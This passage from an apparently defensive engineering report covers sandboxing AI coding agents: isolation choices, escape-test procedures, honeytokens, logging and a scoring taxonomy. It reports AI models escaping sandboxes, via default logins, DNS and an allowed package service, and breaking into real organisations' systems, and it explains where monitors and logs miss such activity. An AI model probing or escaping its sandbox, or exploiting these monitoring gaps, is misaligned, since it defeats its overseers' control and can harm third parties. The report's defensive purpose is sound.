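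The NCSC did not write that advice for coding agents. Marchand and colleagues cite its 2022 cloud guidance and its 2024 container guidance. LexisNexis (2024) describes the container guidance as general advice for businesses that run applications in containers. The NCSC published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC asks for "robust sandboxes" in higher-risk deployments and for network access that is off by default where possible, and warns that agents may discover weaknesses in their own controls. The article mentions no hypervisor minimum.

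The general advice still applies to agents, perhaps with more force, because a coding agent runs strangers' code as part of its job.

People who build virtual-machine sandboxes make the same case. In Superuser, an online magazine from the foundation behind Kata Containers, Janet Kuo says that agents need strict sandboxing if they run generated code, use shell commands or connect to a network. The magazine has an interest in this advice because Kata runs each container in its own small virtual machine. Kuo thinks standard containers may be fine for agents that only summarise text or do calculations, but the company's agent does more than that.

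Anthropic instead concludes that teams should review their own additions most closely, because well-tested isolation software has survived more attacks than anything they are likely to build. Across its products, the hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp (Linux's filter on system calls) were dependable, while the allowlist proxy Anthropic had written failed and let files out. Before launching code execution in its Claude chat product, the company focused most of its security work on network settings, logins between internal services and the software that starts the sandboxes.

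This evidence is incomplete because a company hears about a leak when a researcher reports it, but an attacker who had found an unknown flaw in a hypervisor would keep it secret. Anthropic also says that its models have sometimes escaped a sandbox to finish a task, but it doesn't describe the sandbox. Still, other cases did not involve a flaw in the virtualization. The flaw in Docker Sandboxes was in the credential broker, not the microVM. While UK AISI's researchers were building SandboxEscapeBench, models twice got into the outer virtual machine by using its default logins.

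The NCSC's minimum and Anthropic's experience are compatible, because a hypervisor is well-tested standard software. The risk comes from what a team adds to make a virtual machine convenient, such as shared folders, forwarded logins and a home-made proxy. In *Your AI Agent Will Run Untrusted Code. Now What?*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) reviewed 14 sandboxes for coding agents and found a way for every kind of isolation to fail. They write that isolation protects the host but "doesn't protect the sandbox from itself". They work for Pillar Security, which sells security for AI systems, but their point agrees with the formula, in which no value of e makes up for a large V_in.

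A ready-made virtual machine with few additions is the best default for agents that work unattended and install packages. Where the project can't run in a virtual machine, a well-configured process sandbox is still much better than nothing.

### Four cases

The right level depends mainly on who could attempt an escape and what the escape would reach.

| Case | Who might attempt an escape | What an escape would reach | Minimum isolation |
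|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's laptop | A malicious package, or a misled model | Her keys, accounts and other projects | A process sandbox with tight settings; a microVM for strangers' repositories and unattended work |
| The company's coding agent | A malicious package, or a misled model | A server that holds nothing else | A virtual machine for each job |
| A service for many customers | Anyone who opens an account | Other customers' code and data | A separate virtual machine for each customer |
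| A laboratory testing hacking ability | The model, because the test asks it to attack systems | Whatever is on the same network | A virtual machine on a separate network, on the assumption that it will fail |

#### A developer's laptop

An escape on a laptop can do serious harm, but one developer runs far fewer sessions than a company. If she runs 500 a year and the other invented figures stay the same, cutting e from 0.01 to 0.001 would save $2,250 a year. A ready-made microVM that takes her a day to set up is probably worth it. A process sandbox is a reasonable choice if the microVM would leave her fixing broken file permissions every week, or if she builds native Mac applications that can't run in it.

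A developer's process sandbox has to block access to her keys, refuse connections to unlisted hosts, and prevent writes to settings files. She also has to install kernel updates promptly and stop using the agent while a publicly known kernel flaw has no patch. She should use a microVM instead if the agent will work on a stranger's repository or run overnight, when nobody is there to notice a problem.

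Anthropic suggests matching isolation to the user's ability to judge what the agent is doing, so Claude Code relies partly on the developer's judgment, while Cowork runs code in a virtual machine. This makes sense for office workers, who shouldn't have to interpret shell commands. But it relies too heavily on developers' judgment, since few of Anthropic's own professional testers refused a dangerous command. Developers' expertise is a reason to let them configure the sandbox, but not a good reason to make it weaker.

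#### The company's coding agent

The company should run the sandbox in a microVM on a server that holds nothing else, and enforce the network limits outside the microVM. This is because each job runs install scripts that nobody at the company has read, often with no engineer watching. On the invented figures, the microVM's stronger boundary would save up to $45,000 a year, and the microVM is unlikely to cost that much. If the server is already disposable, the saving is smaller, but so is the harm from a wrong estimate of e.

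If the company's rented servers don't support microVMs, the company can rent a small virtual machine for each job, run an ordinary container inside it, and delete the machine afterwards. The cloud provider's hypervisor then separates the job from everything else, which meets the NCSC's minimum. The agent loop needs a separate virtual machine because it holds the model key. If the loop and the job ran in two containers on one machine, they would share a kernel, and a single kernel flaw would expose the key to the install scripts.

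Source code inside a microVM can still leak through a permitted connection, so the company shouldn't relax its other limits when it adopts stronger isolation.

#### A service for many customers

On a public service that runs customers' agents, an attacker can open an account, run any code and try to escape the sandbox as often as the service allows. A successful escape can expose every other customer on the same server. If 50 customers share a server and each would lose $50,000, V_out is $2.5 million.

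Microsoft says that Windows Server and Linux containers are not a robust security boundary and should not be the only barrier between customers who may be hostile to one another. It recommends hypervisor isolation. That should be the minimum here, with a new virtual machine for each session and none shared between customers.

The main alternative is gVisor. Anthropic uses it to run code in its Claude chat product, with a temporary file system for each session, on servers separate from its other systems. Marchand and colleagues say that the largest AI providers typically use either microVMs or userspace kernels such as gVisor. A provider with its own security engineers can justify that choice, but a small firm starting such a service probably can't and should buy its isolation from a cloud provider. It should also limit how many failed or crashed sessions an account may have, since customers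 can pay for as many attempts to escape the sandbox as they want.

#### A laboratory testing hacking ability

The argument for imperfect isolation depends on specialists being rare, so it fails when a laboratory tests a model's ability to hack. The laboratory runs that test because the model may be a specialist. It may also have turned off the safeguards that would make the model refuse, and it may run thousands of attempts. The laboratory should plan as though e were 1 and concentrate on making V_out small.

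NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack*, published in August 2026 after the summer's incidents, divides agent work into four security profiles. It reserves the "strongest isolation" for the profile that covers red-team tests and frontier models without guardrails. That profile also requires automatic quarantine and communications that are denied by default. Under its recommendations, a red-team agent should rarely have access to production systems, and when it does, it should have less access than an ordinary production agent.

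SandboxEscapeBench provides a useful model for the basic set-up. It runs the container under test inside a virtual machine, so code that escapes the container is still confined to the virtual machine. A second boundary isn't enough by itself for stronger models and open-ended hacking tasks, since OpenAI's agents got out through a package service that the network rules allowed them to reach.

The laboratory should therefore put the virtual machines on dedicated servers, in a network with no route to the internet or to its other systems. It should load packages beforehand instead of providing a live package service. The servers should hold no credentials that work elsewhere. The agent loop still needs a connection to the model, but it can run on a different machine, and the code under test should have no way to use that connection. The NCSC's interim advice adds that an organisation should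 be able to halt an agent immediately, if necessary by cutting it off from its model.

If each escape reaches only an empty server that costs $5,000 to investigate and rebuild, ten certain escapes would cost the laboratory $55,000 in a year. The company's loss is the same when it has moved its valuables out, the chance of escape is 1% and $500,000 is at stake. But the calculation holds only if the code can't get past the empty server. If it can reach someone else's systems, V_out has to include harm to people who never agreed to the test, and the laboratory should not run the test until it has closed that route.

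## Checking the sandbox and noticing when it fails

A laboratory that plans for escapes still has to know which routes out are open, and Anthropic was wrong about this for roughly three months in 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes hacking tests, run with an outside partner, Irregular, in which Claude was told in the prompt that it had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In six runs, the earliest in April, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations, mostly believing that these systems were part of the exercise. Anthropic found out in late July, when OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted it to review 141,006 runs.

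The models didn't have to exploit a flaw in the isolation. A single attempt to connect to an outside address before the first run would probably have revealed the mistake. Such mistakes can last a long time because, as Saltzer and Schroeder explain, normal use may never reveal a rule that wrongly permits something. People quickly notice a rule that wrongly refuses something because it stops their work.

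### A test procedure for the company

The company needs a small test program that runs in sandboxes built exactly like the ones its jobs use and tries things the sandbox should block. First, an engineer plants a fake secret on the host and sets up an internet address that the company controls but hasn't put on any allowlist. She then confirms that an ordinary program outside the sandbox can read the secret and reach the address. Without this check, a mistyped path would look like a successful block.

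| Test | Where it runs | What should happen | What to check outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the planted secret, by its path and through a symbolic link | Code's sandbox | The read fails | The host still holds the secret, so there was something to find |
| Connect to the unlisted address, through any proxy and directly | Both sandboxes | The connection fails | The address received nothing |
| Look up a name in a domain the company runs | Both sandboxes | The lookup fails | The domain's name server received no query |
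| Connect to the cloud metadata service and an internal machine | Both sandboxes | The connection fails | The internal machine received nothing |
| Write a file outside the workspace | Code's sandbox | The write fails, or changes only the virtual disk | The file isn't on the host or in the next job's sandbox |
| Contact the pull-request tool | Code's sandbox | The connection fails | The tool logged no request |
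| Ask the tool to merge a harmless test pull request | Agent loop's sandbox | The tool refuses | The refusal is in the tool's own log |
| Call the model with another account's key | Agent loop's sandbox | The proxy refuses | The other account shows no call |
| Install a package, run the tests, open a pull request | Both sandboxes | Everything works | The pull request appears |

The name lookup has its own row because teams forget it. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a design for running agents in microVMs, cites a case that OpenAI reported in September 2026. A research agent in a training sandbox reached an outside chatbot through DNS, which the network filter didn't cover.

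The merge test has to check the tool's log because GitHub's own approval rule would also stop the merge. If the engineer looked only at GitHub, a broken broker could go unnoticed until somebody changed that rule.

The last row checks that the limits haven't made the job impossible. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents on 89 tasks under increasingly strict limits and found that the strictest set made seven of the tasks impossible. It is better to discover this in a test than after an engineer has hurriedly loosened a rule to get her work done.

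The company should run the full test before first use and after any change to the image, the allowlist, the broker, the isolation software or the host. A shorter version can run at the start of every job. Davidovich and colleagues do this in their benchmark, with probes that try forbidden actions directly, try to get around the limits, and confirm that permitted actions still work. If a restriction is inactive, the run doesn't start. *Parallax* (2026), a design for agents on personal computers, has a similar check for read and write access to host files and for unauthorised connections.

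A sandbox needs testing because its settings may not show everything it can reach. The security company Pluto Security reports that Anthropic's Managed Agents service silently added six Anthropic infrastructure hosts, including `sentry.io` and a staging server, to the allowlist its users had configured. A customer who read only her own list wouldn't have known about these hosts, though Anthropic may have changed this since.

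ControlPlane's *sandbox-probe* is a ready-made tool that reports what code in a sandbox can reach, including sockets like the container manager's. ControlPlane says the tool doesn't yet defend against an agent that rewrites the report, so a company using it should run it without the agent's help.

### What a pass does and doesn't show

Passing a test shows only that the sandbox blocked the attempts in that test on that day. Saltzer and Schroeder call security a negative requirement, which is hard to prove because it means showing that no threat was overlooked.

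The test also measures almost nothing about the strength of the isolation. A container on a kernel with the Copy Fail flaw would pass every row, since none of them tests an attack on the kernel. The company still has to use the approach in the previous section to decide how much isolation it needs.

The tests can also miss leaks through permitted connections. Claude Cowork would probably have passed the tests for planted secrets and unlisted addresses on the day PromptArmor got files out of it. The table has a row about another account's key only because of that leak, and the company should add a row whenever it learns of a new kind of failure.

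A capable model can look for escape routes that nobody thought to list. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside evaluators to have the model under test examine the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape. The model has instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. A person supervises closely, and the test runs without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. Anthropic checked transcripts from its own recent evaluations and found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources, but it found several misconfigurations that models had used.

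The company could do the same whenever it adopts a new model. An escape would show that the sandbox can be escaped, but a failed attempt is weaker evidence that the sandbox is secure, because the model may have given up early or a later model may be better at escaping.

### Signs of failure during a job

Refused requests are the easiest sign to collect but hard to interpret, because ordinary work produces many of them. In the study by Davidovich and colleagues, the strictest limits lowered all 12 agents' task completion rates by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points. The additional failures mostly ended in timeouts or wrong solutions, and few runs stopped early. An agent that asks three times for a package it can't have is probably stuck. One that tries an internal address, then the metadata service, then the log store's settings is exploring, and the company should stop that job.

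An agent may misuse a permitted service without the sandbox refusing any requests. Anthropic warns that after a planted instruction has led an agent to send data out, "the log just shows a successful, authorized API call". The company running the agent has to compare the requests with what the job needs. The leap-day fix needs one pull request and the project's usual packages, so a pull-request description many pages long deserves attention even though the tool allowed it.

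A planted secret, or honeytoken, gives a clearer sign because no part of the job requires it. *PHANTOM* (2026) traces the concept to Spitzner, whose categories were false user accounts, files, database records and credentials. The company could leave a false cloud key in the usual place inside the code's sandbox and have the cloud provider raise an alarm if anyone tries to use it. That sandbox has no route to the internet, so an alarm would mean that something had read the key and that the key had left the sandbox.

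*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) gives the chance of catching a thief who picks one credential at random:

chance of detection = k / (m + k) × (1 − β)

Here m is the number of real credentials the thief can see, k is the number of false ones, and β is the chance that the alarm fails. With one real credential, three false ones and a β of 10%, the chance of detecting the thief is 67.5%. It falls sharply if the thief can tell which credential is real, for example from how the program uses it.

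An attacker could easily find the real password in the company's sandbox because it is in the test settings, but it opens only a disposable database. Any credentials there that appear to open something more valuable are fake.

The company should stop the job when an alarm goes off, whether or not the cause is an attack. The agent may instead have gone looking for another token after an authentication error, as one did in an incident recorded in Anthropic's internal log.

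A crash should also be treated as a possible failed escape, because models often crashed the sandbox in the escape benchmark. Restarting the sandbox automatically would destroy the evidence. For any serious warning sign, an automatic rule should cut the sandbox's network and revoke the job's token, then save a copy of the disk before the sandbox is removed. Every few months, an engineer can test this by using the planted key and timing how long it takes for the network to go down and a colleague to respond.

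### Compromise recording

Besides work factor, Saltzer and Schroeder took one other idea from physical security, compromise recording. Their example is an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy file cabinet. A thief can get the papers, but he has to damage the cabinet, so the owner will know. If she knows somebody has seen a plan, she may be able to replace it.

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) doubted that computers could reliably record security breaches, because stealing data usually leaves no physical damage and a clever attacker can erase records stored on the same system. By the time Smith (2012) reviewed their principles, compromise recording had become essential to secure systems in the form of event logging and auditing.

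The company's log store is outside the sandbox, so a hostile script can't remove entries from it. That answers the objection about tampering but not the one about discovery, because a log outside the sandbox can reliably record only what crosses the boundary. If the script reads every file in the sandbox and sends nothing out, the broker and the proxy record nothing.

A recorder inside the sandbox can capture more, but code can often bypass it. *Tracekit Box* points out that an agent in an ordinary environment can open a connection or read a key without going through the program that keeps the record. In its design, the host controls every exit from the microVM and signs a record of what passes through. The signature makes later changes to the record detectable, but it can't show that the list of exits was complete, so traffic could still leave by an unknown route without being recorded.

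### What a virtual machine hides from the company

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software looks for suspicious programs and file changes as they happen. It couldn't monitor activity inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine because it could detect Cowork only as a single hypervisor process.

Event logs that administrators retrieve afterwards help an investigator work out what happened, but a script can send out a file in seconds, before anyone fetches them. In Anthropic's own evaluations, the break-ins that began in April went unnoticed until July. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after the fact. It has since added a classifier that checks for attempts to probe or leave the test environment and for unexpected internet access. If the classifier flags an action, the system blocks it before it runs,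 ends the task and alerts a person.

The company can regain some live monitoring by sending alerts from the proxy, the package store and the pull-request tool as requests arrive. These alerts work even if hostile code controls the whole virtual machine. The company can also run a monitoring program inside the virtual machine to show processes and file changes, but code that takes over the guest kernel could switch that program off. The security staff should agree to this arrangement before the first job, since a microVM may otherwise break a rule that every machine must run endpoint detection and response (EDR) software.

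### Upkeep

A sandbox that passed its tests can become unsafe within months, even if nobody changes its settings, because researchers publish new flaws and suppliers change their products.

| When | What the company does |
|---|---|
| A fix appears for the kernel or isolation software | Patches the host and rebuilds the image with a patched guest kernel, then runs the full test |
| A job ends | Deletes the sandbox and revokes the job's token |
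| On a schedule, and after any serious alarm | Replaces longer-lived secrets, such as the model key and the signing key of any certificate authority it uses |
| A third-party component changes | Reviews what it may reach and which secrets it may use |
| The company adopts a new model | Reruns the tests, has the model probe the sandbox, and reviews the threat table |

With a microVM, the company can easily forget to update the guest when it updates the host. Reusing an old image also brings back its flaws, so the company should delete old images once a patched one works.

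Deleting the sandbox doesn't remove planted instructions saved outside it. Anthropic warns that an instruction planted in saved memory, an instruction file or a shared workspace loads again each time the agent starts. The company running the agent should start each job with an empty memory and take instruction files only from the reviewed main branch.

An engineer can read a local component's code and pin its version, so it won't change without her knowledge. Remote tools are harder to control because their owners can change them after she has approved them. Anthropic suggests testing unfamiliar ones with fake data first. An update can also send a secret to a different place, as the flaw in Docker Sandboxes showed, so the review should check where each secret is allowed to go as well as who requests it.

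### Scoring sandboxes on seven layers

Suppliers use the word "sandboxed" for anything from a read-only folder to a microVM, which makes their products hard to compare. The *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, published in March 2026, tries to fix this by scoring a sandbox separately on seven layers. Each layer gets a strength from 0 to 4:

- 0: there is no limit.
- 1: the code can ignore the limit, as with a proxy set only through environment variables.
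- 2: a separate program enforces it, and an operator can change it.
- 3: the kernel enforces it, and nobody can loosen it during the session.
- 4: the processor's virtualization enforces it, or the protected thing doesn't exist inside the sandbox.

A second score, for granularity, runs from 0 to 3 and measures how finely the operator can set the limit. Applying the taxonomy's tables to the company's design gives roughly these strengths:

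| Layer | Strength | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compute isolation | 4 | A microVM |
| Resource limits | 4 | Fixed memory and processor share for each virtual machine |
| Files | 4 | A separate disk with no host folders |
| Network | 3 | A filter outside the virtual machine |
| Secrets | 4 | A broker outside the sandbox |
| Actions | 2 | The pull-request tool's rules |
| Logs | 2 | A record of each command and request |

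Scoring the layers separately exposes the most important mistake, which is to combine a strong virtual machine with an open network and readable secrets. A single overall grade could hide it. In *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, the post that introduced the project, georgebuilds calls this combination the most common set-up and a false sense of security. He gives the cloud service E2B a 4 for its microVM but a 1 for secrets, because the agent can read them as environment variables.

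The taxonomy also uses its strength scores to judge whether a sandbox addresses each of seven threats, and these verdicts are much less reliable. It counts data theft as "addressed" if files, network and secrets all score at least 2 for strength. Claude Cowork would have met that standard when PromptArmor got files out of it. Its weakness was a proxy that checked only the destination of network traffic. The taxonomy would record this under granularity, but the verdicts are based only on strength.

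The verdict on escapes has a similar problem, because the score doesn't include whether anyone has installed the latest patches. A container with kernel-enforced filters scores 3 for isolation, and adding memory caps is enough to mark escape as addressed. Red Hat's policy sandbox had such filters, yet a published kernel flaw let code reach another container.

When a team combines two products, the taxonomy rates each layer at the higher of the two products' strengths. This can overstate the strength of the combination if one product runs inside the other, as in Red Hat's set-up, where code that took over the guest kernel could have disabled the network filter.

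In the TechRadar opinion article *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of Coder, which sells development environments, praises the strength scale but identifies two omissions. The scores don't cover what happens after containment fails, such as stopping the agent or replacing its keys, or how quickly an alert reaches a person. He also tried to score the environment OpenAI's agents escaped from, and found that OpenAI's public account left out most of what he needed.

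Most of the published scores are based on documentation. The project also supplies a program, `ast-probe`, that tests a sandbox from inside. However, it can report no isolation when the sandbox is a virtual machine with an ordinary kernel, and the company keeps its logs outside the sandbox, where the program can't detect them.

The company's design would count as addressing all seven threats, including malicious packages, but a malicious package could still put a harmful change in the pull request. The layer scores can help the company draw up a shortlist and ask a supplier why it scored a 1 on any layer. The company should rely on its own tests to decide whether to run a job.
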